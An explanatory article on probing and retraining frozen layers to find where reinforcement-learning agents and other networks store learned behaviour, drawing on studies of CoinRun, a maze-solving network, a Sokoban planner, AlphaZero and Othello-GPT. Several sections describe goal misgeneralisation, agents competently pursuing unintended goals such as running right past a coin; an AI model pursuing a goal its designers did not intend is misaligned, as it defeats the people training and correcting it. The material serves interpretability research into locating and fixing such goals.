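# Freezing layers and retraining a small head to locate learned behaviour in reinforcement-learning agents

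## What it means to freeze part of an agent and retrain the rest

Freezing and retraining is a way to find which part of a neural network carries something the network has learned. A researcher keeps the weights of some layers fixed, adds new layers on top, trains only the new ones, and checks whether the old behaviour, or the information behind it, comes back. Much of the method comes from work on image classifiers. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) chooses actions in an environment such as a video game, and training changes its network so that it collects more reward. Such an agent can learn to pursue a goal skilfully that nobody intended, and anyone who wants to correct it would like to know which layers to change.

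### An agent that acts from images

Most agents in this literature take a picture of a game as input and output a move. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a standard design for Atari games. Its input is the last four frames of the game in greyscale, at 84 by 84 pixels. Three convolutional layers slide small filters across the frames, record where each filter's pattern occurs, and reduce the result to 3,136 numbers. These numbers are the features, and the layers that compute them are the encoder. The encoder feeds two fully connected layers of 64 units each, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer below. These layers feed a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible action, and a value head, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In the wider sense, the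 head is everything above the encoder. It need not be small, and in this agent it holds 72.5 per cent of the weights.

Such agents are usually trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and making several passes of updates over the recorded play. The updates raise the probability of actions that turned out better than the value estimate and lower the probability of those that turned out worse. The objective does not reward moving an action's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20 per cent, from what it was during the recorded play, which keeps a single batch from wrecking the policy. When the policy and value heads share an encoder, one objective combines their errors, so both shape the encoder's features.

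A larger example is a network that solves mazes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues analysed its internal workings in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze, and the episode ends with a reward of 10 when it reaches a piece of cheese. The network receives a 64-by-64 colour image of the whole maze and has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image, and its only fully connected layers are at the very end. About halfway up, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers.

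The mouse has only five moves (four directions and standing still), but the network has 15 outputs. An earlier blog post by the same team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), explains that this is because Langosco and colleagues used one architecture for every game. In the maze, several outputs therefore stand for the same move, and seven of the 15 mean standing still.

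### Freezing one part and training the other

The agent's output can be written as h(φ(x)), where x is the observed image, φ is the encoder that turns it into features, and h is the head that turns those features into action probabilities. Freezing φ means leaving its weights out of every update, so each image keeps producing the same features and training can change only what the head does with them. If two images that require different moves have identical features, no head, however large, can tell them apart. If the features differ, a large head can do a good deal of its own computation on them.

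One can also freeze the head h and retrain the encoder φ. The error signal then passes back through the fixed head and changes the encoder, which has to learn features that the old head already turns into the right moves. This is a fairly loose constraint, because if each action has some set of feature values that makes the old head choose it, a flexible encoder can learn to supply those values. Success therefore shows rather little about what the old head contained.

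The researcher chooses where φ ends and h begins. In the maze network, the cut could come after the last convolution or halfway through the network. In a layer sweep, the researcher runs the same test at every cut and compares the scores.

The simplest head is linear, with one layer of weights and no hidden units. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed attaching such heads to every layer of a network as a general tool for inspecting it. In the notation above, their formula is:

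softmax(Wφ(x) + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row of weights per output, and b holds one constant per output. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. On Norton's 3,136 features, with 15 outputs like those of the maze network, W has 3,136 × 15 = 47,040 entries and b has 15, for a total of 47,055 parameters. The same head halfway up the maze network would need 491,535, because that layer has more than ten times as many features. Alain and Bengio faced even larger heads in an image classifier whose early layers had a few million features. They fitted their heads to a random subset of those features, because the full heads would have taken up gigabytes and might have memorised their training examples.

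A deeper head adds at least one hidden nonlinear layer, so it can combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot. It also has far more trainable weights. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of head on a tiny frozen encoder with two features and three outputs. The linear head has 6 parameters, and the deeper head, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 4,547.

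### Three experiments that share a name

Researchers use "linear probing" for at least three different experiments, and a result from one does not carry over to the others.

In a readout test, the researcher trains a head by supervised learning to predict a label from frozen features. The agent does not use this head to choose actions. Alain and Bengio compared their heads to thermometers because the heads measure a layer without influencing it. The labels can be almost anything. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) uses the true values of the variables that determine the game's image. *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) uses an expert player's action and whether a reward occurs, over 100,000 recorded frames. Each fit in the 2023 paper took under five minutes on a single graphics processor.

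A readout test's score measures how well a given kind of head can predict the label from a given layer. A head can score well by relying on something that merely correlates with the label. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) fits linear heads to frozen robot-control policies, using recorded task attempts, to look for signs of eventual success. Such a head could do well by recognising which task the robot is on or how much time has passed. The researchers therefore compared moments from the same task at the same elapsed time, and afterwards used the same head to choose among the policy's candidate actions.

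In a behaviour test, the new head chooses the agent's actions. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man. They then changed how the enemies moved, froze the convolutional layers and retrained the fully connected ones for 25 million steps. They reasoned that an agent whose convolutional layers had learned something useful should be able to build a new policy on them. The agents that had coped better with small changes to the original game did not consistently do better after retraining. The score in this test is the reward that the retrained agent collects, which depends on what the features contain, whether the head can compute the right moves from them, and whether training finds the weights in the time allowed. Some behaviour tests use imitation instead of reward,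 so the head learns to copy recorded actions before the researcher lets it act.

Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, ran both tests on the same encoder and got opposite results. In their simplest game, a block crosses the screen and has to jump when it is exactly 14 pixels from an obstacle. They trained an agent on 70 versions of the game, with the obstacle in different places, then reused its frozen encoder on 70 others. Linear heads predicted the correct action from the frozen features with 100 per cent accuracy. But when they trained policy and value heads on those features with PPO, the agent did worse than one trained entirely from scratch on the new versions.

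Selective fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and continues training one block of layers while the others stay frozen. It needs no new head, and the block can be anywhere in the network. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that tuning a few adjacent layers can beat tuning the whole network, and that the best layers to tune depend on the kind of change in the data. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) describes an agent that keeps the first three layers of its encoder frozen and trains the last one along with the model it uses to predict its environment. Arnold and Sha moved the boundary between frozen and trained layers upwards step by step. They could freeze the early layers without reducing performance, and doing so improved it on some simulated robot tasks. Such experiments identify layers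 where changes are enough to fit the network to a new task, but these need not be the layers that hold the old behaviour.

### Does the wrong goal sit in the encoder or in the head?

Much of the interest in these experiments comes from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a situation that differs from training but pursues a goal nobody intended. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, the reward the agent's conduct appears to optimise. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path through the new environment, that it comes from an agent optimising some reward or from a device with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent collects little of the intended reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation than the second.

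Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Nothing in training had distinguished getting the coin from going right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

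They did the same with the maze. In training the cheese was always in the top-right corner, and when they moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained versions in which the cheese could be anywhere within a larger corner region, and Mini and colleagues studied the network trained with a region of five by five squares. In test mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, that network's mouse reached the cheese about 71 per cent of the time.

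Two explanations fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour. The encoder may hardly represent the coin, since nothing in training depended on distinguishing it from the wall beside it. In that case, no new head trained on the frozen features could make the agent seek the coin. Alternatively, the encoder may represent the coin well enough but the head gives it no weight, in which case retraining the head on levels with scattered coins should fix the problem.

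In one CoinRun experiment, the policy head and the value head shared a convolutional encoder but had learned different wrong goals. The value estimate was highest when the player stood just in front of the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the player went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Both heads receive the same features, so the difference between "reach the wall" and "go right" must arise in the heads. The experiment doesn't show why neither head learned the coin as its goal, since both would also be pushed towards substitutes if the encoder's features barely represented the coin. The maze network looks more promising for retraining only the later layers, because the mouse finds the cheese too often for the earlier layers to be discarding information about it, and Mini and colleagues found channels inside the network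 that track the cheese's position.

The goal an agent learns also depends on the order of its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. They trained 96 of these agents in two stages, each with its own target. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, agents learned a much weaker preference for the second target's new feature than they otherwise would have.

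Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite in another maze, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time. Which cue an agent prefers probably depends on details of the images and the network. The persistence of older preferences matters more here, because every behaviour test and every round of fine-tuning is a second stage of training, and an old goal may last through it. Brown and Young measured these preferences from behaviour alone, so their results don't show which layers carried the older ones.

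Researchers disagree about how well freezing and retraining can locate a learned behaviour. Some conclude that frozen layers carry a behaviour if a small head trained on top of them restores it. Others argue that when a linear head fails, this shows only that the head was too weak to use what the layers contain. Still others accept neither result as evidence of location, and argue that only intervening on the trained network's activations or weights can show where it produces a behaviour.

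## The view that a small retrained head shows which layers carry the behaviour

The argument for this view is that a linear head can compute only a weighted sum of the frozen features, which is not enough to trace a route through a maze or work out an opponent's next move. If the head still gives correct answers to questions that take a lot of computation, including in situations outside its training data, the frozen layers must have done nearly all of that computation.

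Suppose a network receives the product of two large primes, and a linear head on one of its layers predicts the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by three. A weighted sum of the product's digits can't predict this remainder, so the layers below the head must have done most of the computation needed to factor the number, even if nothing in the network represents the remainder itself. The head may still do the last step, such as the tenth layer of a ten-layer computation. If the label is easy to compute, the head might do all of the computation. The argument is therefore strongest for labels that are hard to compute from the agent's observations.

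Alain and Bengio sought to explain why later layers are better for classification even though a layer cannot contain more information about an image than the layer below it, which is its only source. Formally, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. They compared a photograph of a lion with a listing of the raw bytes in the image file. The listing contains more information, but a person could recognise the danger only from the photograph. On this account, layers make information easier to use, and a linear head's score measures how easy it has become. Fitting a linear head is also a convex problem, with no poor local solutions where training could get stuck, so a low score is unlikely to be due to failed optimisation.

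They tested this on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, with a linear head after each of its 16 blocks. The error was 99 per cent at the input, 94 per cent after the first block, 51 per cent after the thirteenth and 31 per cent after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. Training pushes only the final layer to be linearly decodable, so the steady improvement below it is a by-product. Part of that improvement may come from the heads, since the later blocks have up to eight times as many channels and so gave their heads more features. But the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent across six blocks with the same number of channels, and the size of the head cannot explain that drop.

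Alain and Bengio also used the small heads to find layers that did nothing. They built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned its task. The heads showed no useful signal passing through the bypassed half, which the network's overall error would not have revealed.

### How a layer sweep works

For an agent, the procedure has five steps.

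1. The researcher runs the trained agent, with its weights fixed, for hundreds or thousands of episodes and records its observations. Whole episodes go into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the test images into the training set.
2. The researcher labels each recorded moment. Some labels, such as the position of a coin, come from the game's internal state. Others, such as the direction in which the agent will next enter a square, depend on what happens later in the episode.
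3. The researcher passes the observations through the network once and stores the activations of every layer. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but 6,000 a second when they read stored features from a disk. The difference matters because training a head takes many passes over the data.
4. The researcher trains one head per layer, with the same data and settings each time, and another on the raw observation for comparison. A penalty on large weights helps to prevent memorisation when a layer has thousands of features.
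5. The researcher scores each head on the test episodes and plots the scores against depth.

The best-known sweep of a game-playing network is in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network has 20 blocks with 16,384 activations each, followed by a policy head and a value head. The paper took positions from 100,000 recorded human games. As labels, it used the terms that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate a position, along with 116 concepts of the team's own, such as forks and pins. The team repeated the sweep at many points in AlphaZero's training, which showed when a concept became decodable as well as where. For comparison, they trained heads that took the raw board as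 input, and heads that predicted random numbers instead of a concept.

For concepts with a numerical value, they scored each head by r², which is 1 if the head predicts every value exactly and 0 if it always predicts the average. Their curves include all the shapes a sweep usually produces.

A rise in accuracy from one layer to a later one means that the layers in between have made the label easier to read. Accuracy on whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move rose through the whole network. Accuracy on captures should rise gradually because each convolution combines only neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop takes several layers to travel along a diagonal. Captures by nearby pieces should become decodable before long-range ones. Predictions of Stockfish's overall evaluation, a much more complex label, reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, but only once AlphaZero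 had trained for 64,000 steps.

A plateau means that the label remains about as readable in later layers. This is expected in a network like AlphaZero's, where each block adds its output to a copy of its input, so a readable label tends to stay readable until something overwrites it. The start of a plateau is therefore more informative than its length. If the score is already high at the input, the plateau provides no information about the network, as when a head can read the number of pieces directly from the board.

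If a head's score falls near the output, the network may have used the information and then discarded it, or it may have re-encoded it in a form that a linear head cannot read. In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, scores for threats and for the balance of pieces peaked in early layers and then dropped sharply, so a researcher who tested only the last layer would have missed them. McGrath and colleagues concluded that these were probably intermediate results, useful to later layers but not feeding directly into the choice of move.

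Even the heads' errors were consistent with this view. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the prediction of the tenth block's head differed most from Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish relies on its search, rather than its evaluation, to handle such captures. AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little by itself. The head had been trained to match Stockfish, so its errors probably came from AlphaZero's own assessment of those positions.

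McGrath and colleagues warned that their method measures correlation, not causation. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later described a way to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero without human labels. As a further check, the researchers kept only the concepts they could teach to another AI agent, then gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on them.

### A Sokoban agent's plans

The strongest evidence from an agent comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. A careless push can make the level impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent has no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. It has three recurrent layers, which keep a memory from one moment to the next and run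 three times before each move. Each layer's memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two directions for each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Each had five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can read them off the current board without working out a plan.

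A 1-by-1 head used only the 32 numbers at the square it was predicting, and with five possible answers it had 160 parameters. A 3-by-3 head also used the eight surrounding squares and had 1,440 parameters. Bush and colleagues trained the heads on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. For comparison, they also trained heads of both sizes on the raw observation. Since the right answer for most squares is "never", they scored the heads with macro F1, which gives all five answers equal weight and so does not reward a head for always choosing the most common one.

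The heads on the agent's memory did far better than those on the raw board at every layer. This comparison is fairly weak because the raw-board heads received only one or nine squares as input, and an untrained network would be a harder test. However, the scores also rose during training, mostly early on, which an untrained network's ability to mix information from different squares would not explain.

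Scores varied little between layers, with layer 2 slightly ahead of layer 1. Widening the heads to nine squares barely improved scores on the agent's memory but improved them a great deal on the raw board. The sweep therefore located the plan quite precisely on the grid, at the square it concerned, but did not tie it to a single layer. Bush and colleagues inferred that the agent refines its plan from layer to layer.

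Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave its layers 15 extra rounds of computation. The plan decoded by the 1-by-1 heads became more accurate over those rounds. Each head has 160 parameters and does the same computation in every round, so the improvement must have come from the agent. In some levels, they added a wall after the agent had formed a plan, and the decoded route changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes kept its old plan.

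Finally, they tested whether the agent used the information the heads had decoded. A 1-by-1 head's weights for an answer form a vector of 32 numbers, and adding this vector to the agent's memory at a square should push the agent towards that answer. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

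| Route changed | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From trained heads | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | From trained heads | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The directions the heads found therefore affect what the agent does, which makes steering much better evidence than a readout score alone. But steering revealed differences between layers that the sweep had missed. In another set of 200 levels, the agent had to avoid pushing a box onto the nearest target, because this would block a corridor it still needed to enter. Without steering, it failed all of them. At layer 2, adding the vector for the agent's own movement into the corridor often led it to solve the level, while the vector for the box did no better than a random one. At layer 3, the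 box vector worked much better than the movement vector. The layers seem to have different roles, even though heads could read the plan about equally well from all of them.

Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of similar planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrent layers, where the plan seemed to develop from layer to layer. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents the original Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without sharing the findings. On average, the team recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings. It did better at finding labels that heads could predict than at steering the agent or explaining how it planned. The team had no web access, but the original paper may have been in its models' training data, so the result only weakly confirms the findings.

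### Subgoals in the middle of a network

The Sokoban curve was nearly flat, but Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found a clearer pattern across depth in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict the moves of expert agents that had to visit coloured squares in a particular order. Each task combined some of four subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit in turn. The training data contained no rewards or subgoal labels, so the network could infer an expert's current subgoal only from the board and the moves so far.

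Linear heads predicted the subgoal with about 30 per cent accuracy in the early layers, jumping to about 50 per cent around the middle. Guessing among four subgoals would give roughly 25 per cent. No head could be right every time, because an expert's first few steps often fit more than one subgoal. Accuracy fell again near the output, but only in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps. Kobayashi and colleagues describe decoding as strong through to the final layer in their main account of the results, so the fall was probably modest.

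They then inserted a small trainable module between two layers to steer the network towards a chosen subgoal. The module worked best near the middle of the network. When they used a separate module for each subgoal and switched the modules on in the right order, the network completed longer sequences than any in its training data. Subgoals were still decodable near the output, but changing the activations there was less effective. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the later layers translating a subgoal into individual moves. If they are right, the best place to change a goal is where it first becomes decodable, which is also where someone who holds this section's view would locate it.

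### Retraining only the last layer

The same argument applies when the new head controls the network's output. The clearest demonstration comes from image classifiers that rely on a spurious cue, one that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used the Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds. In 95 per cent of the training images the background matches the bird, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. They removed the trained network's last layer, froze the rest and trained a new linear head on a small set of images with equal numbers of every combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst-classified combination rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. On CelebA, a set of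 celebrity photographs where hair colour is the label and gender the misleading cue, it rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on each dataset.

The new head could not have learned to recognise birds by itself, so the frozen layers must already have contained the relevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this with a classifier whose training images always had a matching background. It scored 38.4 per cent on its worst combination of bird and background, but 94 per cent with the same head when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned what the birds looked like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. However, these classifiers started from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, which may have supplied the bird features.

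They also trained smaller networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half was a simple handwritten digit and the bottom half a harder image, and in training both always pointed to the same answer. The networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0 per cent in the worst case when the halves disagreed. A new linear head could still recover the harder half with high accuracy if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit was misleading in just 1 per cent of the training images, a new head on the frozen features could reach near-optimal accuracy even for the photographs.

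Retraining the last layer has limits even when the network already contains the needed features. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34 per cent by retraining its last layer on images with misleading textures. Training the whole network on such images gave 81.4 per cent. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retraining the last layer of medical image classifiers improved accuracy in the worst-performing groups but left the classifiers susceptible to spurious cues.

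### When an earlier layer is the right one to retrain

A new last layer helps when the features are fine but the network uses them wrongly. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, researchers tuned one block at a time on a small amount of new data and found that the best block depended on what had changed. Tuning the first block worked best when the new images were blurred or noisy. A middle block was best when the categories stayed the same but contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables. The last layer was best when the images stayed the same but the correct response changed, as in Waterbirds, CelebA and a test in which the researchers reversed the numbering of the categories.

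A two-layer network shows why. Its output is vᵀφ(Bx), where x is the input, B is the first layer's weights, φ is a fixed nonlinear function and v is the last layer's weights. Suppose an invertible matrix A distorts every input, so the network receives Ax. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the distortion exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx, and v can stay the same. If instead every correct output doubles, replacing v with 2v is enough and B can stay the same. In each case, changing one layer repairs the network completely, but the other layer may have no setting that does.

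According to this view, an error is easiest to correct by tuning the block where it arises. But the difference between blocks depends on how much new data there is. With blurred and noisy images, the advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as the researchers added training images. Given enough data, training can compensate for a fault in one layer by changing others.

### What this would mean for an agent with the wrong goal

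Langosco and colleagues pointed out that goal misgeneralisation can resemble a classifier's reliance on unreliable features, since both systems perform well in training, where the cues occur together, and fail when the cues occur apart. If the resemblance holds, the CoinRun agent's encoder represents the coin, and retraining the head on levels with scattered coins should correct the agent.

The classifier results also suggest when this might fail. In the original CoinRun levels the coin was always beside the end wall, which corresponds to images whose two halves always agree. The encoder may then lack the harder feature, so the result would depend largely on how easily it could detect the coin. Langosco and colleagues' version, with the coin moved in 2 per cent of levels, resembles the less extreme case, in which the encoder had usable features even with photographs of cars and trucks.

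An agent's head also has a harder task than a classifier's, because it must choose an action, and the coin's location alone does not determine which action to take. A new linear head needs features that already indicate which moves lead to the coin, and an agent that has always run to the right may never have computed them. A larger head could compute the route itself, but its success would be weaker evidence about what the old layers contained.

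Tuning one block at a time would test more directly which layers carry the behaviour. If the agent sees the coin but gives it no weight, tuning the last layers on a few levels with scattered coins should correct it. If the encoder barely represents the coin, tuning an earlier block should work better. The comparison would need a small, fixed set of levels or demonstrations, because an agent that keeps playing generates new data and might eventually learn the right goal whichever block is tuned.

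A brief search of research papers found no experiment of either kind on an agent with a misgeneralised goal, although one may exist. The nearest work, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), describes a way of choosing training levels to reduce the problem. The method favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so training is more likely to include levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute. The researchers found that this made agents more robust to goal misgeneralisation, but the method does not show which layers hold a wrong goal that an agent has already learned.

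Some robotics researchers already choose which layers to retrain based on assumptions about where behaviour is stored. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a robot-navigation system that freezes its encoder and the lower layers of its path-generating decoder, and retrains only the decoder's top layers and the action head. The paper's rationale is that lower layers hold general knowledge of space and movement, while upper layers hold task-specific behaviour. Arnold and Sha similarly proposed that a layer needs fine-tuning only if it computes something specific to the task. Neither study retrained an agent that was competently pursuing the wrong goal, and in such an agent that goal may have shaped the lower layers too.

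## The view that a failed linear head shows only that the head is too weak

When a linear head succeeds on a hard question, the layers below it have probably computed most of what the answer requires. A failure is harder to interpret, because the frozen features can contain everything needed for the right answer even though no weighted sum of them gives it. Researchers who hold this view therefore treat the failure as weak evidence about what the layers contain, and they try other heads before concluding that something is missing.

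### A game with two rows

Suppose a game has only two rows, numbered 0 and 1. The frozen encoder produces two features, the agent's row a and the goal's row b. The agent should move sideways towards the goal if the rows match, and change rows first if they differ.

| Agent's row a | Goal's row b | Right move | max(0, a − b) | max(0, b − a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 |
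| 0 | 1 | Change rows | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Change rows | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear head computes s = w₁a + w₂b + c and changes rows when s is positive. The two cases with matching rows require c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. The other two cases require w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and c satisfy both, so the head gets at most three cases right. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and c = −0.5, it gets three right and fails only when the agent and the goal are both in row 1.

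Training doesn't find even the weights that get three cases right. Researchers usually train such heads to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the head gives to the right answer. If the four cases are equally common, the loss is lowest, at −ln 0.5 = 0.693, when all three parameters are zero and the head gives each move a probability of 0.5 in every case. This minimum is global because the loss is convex. A head with no features would have the same loss. The weights that get three cases right have a higher loss, 0.781, because they give the wrong move a probability of 82 per cent in the fourth case. A researcher would therefore see a score no better than chance, although the two features completely determine the right move.

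A deeper head with two hidden ReLU units solves the problem. Each unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. One unit can compute max(0, a − b) and the other max(0, b − a). Their sum is |a − b|, which is 0 when the rows match and 1 when they differ. The output k|a − b| − k/2 is right in all four cases, and the loss approaches zero as k grows. This head has nine parameters, compared with three for the linear head.

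If the encoder had computed |a − b| itself, or had a feature for "same row", a linear head would have been enough. The linear head's score therefore depends on where the researcher cuts the network. It is perfect if the cut is just above those two ReLU units and at chance level if the cut is just below them.

Many agents, including Norton's, have such layers above the cut, and training pushes the encoder only to produce features that those layers can use.

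### Unfinished computation and nonlinear storage

In the two-row game, the encoder hasn't compared the rows yet. Another encoder might have compared them but stored the result in a form that a linear head can't read. Suppose it has one feature, z, which is 0 when the rows differ. When they match, z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on something unrelated, such as the background colour. A linear head on z fails because z averages zero whether or not the rows match. A deeper head succeeds by computing |z|. With both encoders, a linear head fails and a nonlinear head succeeds, although only the second encoder has compared the rows.

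Path-finding in a maze is a more realistic case of unfinished computation. An encoder might have linearly decodable features for the mouse's position, the cheese's position and every wall. The right first move would still depend on all the walls jointly, since a gap in one wall matters only if the mouse can reach it. One standard method marks the squares next to the cheese, then the open squares next to those, and continues until it reaches the mouse. A layer that combines only neighbouring squares can do one round of marking, so a route of 20 squares takes about 20 layers. A head with a single hidden layer could represent the answer in principle, but it might need an impractical number of units. Even a head deeper than a linear one can therefore fail on features that contain all the necessary information.

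The trained maze network works out routes. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, many channels in its last convolutional layer have a simple meaning, such as "go up" or "go left". These channels show the path to the cheese when it is in the top-right region used in training, but often show the path to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere.

Retraining a linear head on that layer might fail to correct the mouse because the features just below the head often encode a route to the wrong place. Earlier layers could still track the cheese, and Mini and colleagues found that some channels do.

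A small text classifier, built in 2026 as an interpretability puzzle, is a clear case of nonlinear storage. It detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether the text asks a question or mentions food, a colour or a country. Linear heads on a hidden layer of 64 units scored at least 0.995 on seven of the properties, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For countries, the linear head scored 0.487, but a deeper head scored 0.987. The network itself detected countries with over 95 per cent accuracy, so its later layers were using information that the linear head had missed.

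The network stored two unrelated properties on one axis of its activations. Texts that mention food fall on one side of zero, and all other texts fall on the other side. Texts that mention a country fall close to zero, and the rest fall far from it in either direction. The squared distance from zero alone detected countries with a score of 0.976. The puzzle's designers chose this case because it defeats linear heads, so it shows that networks can store properties this way, but not that they commonly do. In a follow-up experiment, a network trained to prevent linear heads from detecting countries succeeded and could still detect them itself.

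### Othello and the choice of labels

The best-known failure of a linear head comes from a network trained on the board game Othello, not from a reinforcement-learning agent. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language-model architecture to predict a legal next move from lists of moves alone, without the rules or any view of the board. They called the network Othello-GPT. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

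Li and colleagues then trained heads to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear heads did badly at every layer, with errors between 20.4 and 23.1 per cent. About 53 per cent of the squares were empty, so a head that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would do almost as well, with an error of about 23.5 per cent. Heads with one hidden layer were wrong 11.3 per cent of the time after the first layer of the network and only 1.7 per cent after the seventh. A sweep with linear heads alone would have produced a nearly flat error curve and missed most of what the network was doing.

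They concluded that the network represented the board, but not linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear heads did better than the deeper heads had done with black and white labels.

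| Study | Network | Head | Labels | Lowest error at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Untrained | Linear | Black, white, empty | 26.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Untrained | Deeper | Black, white, empty | 25.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Trained | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Trained | Deeper | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Trained | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
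| Nanda and colleagues | Trained | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

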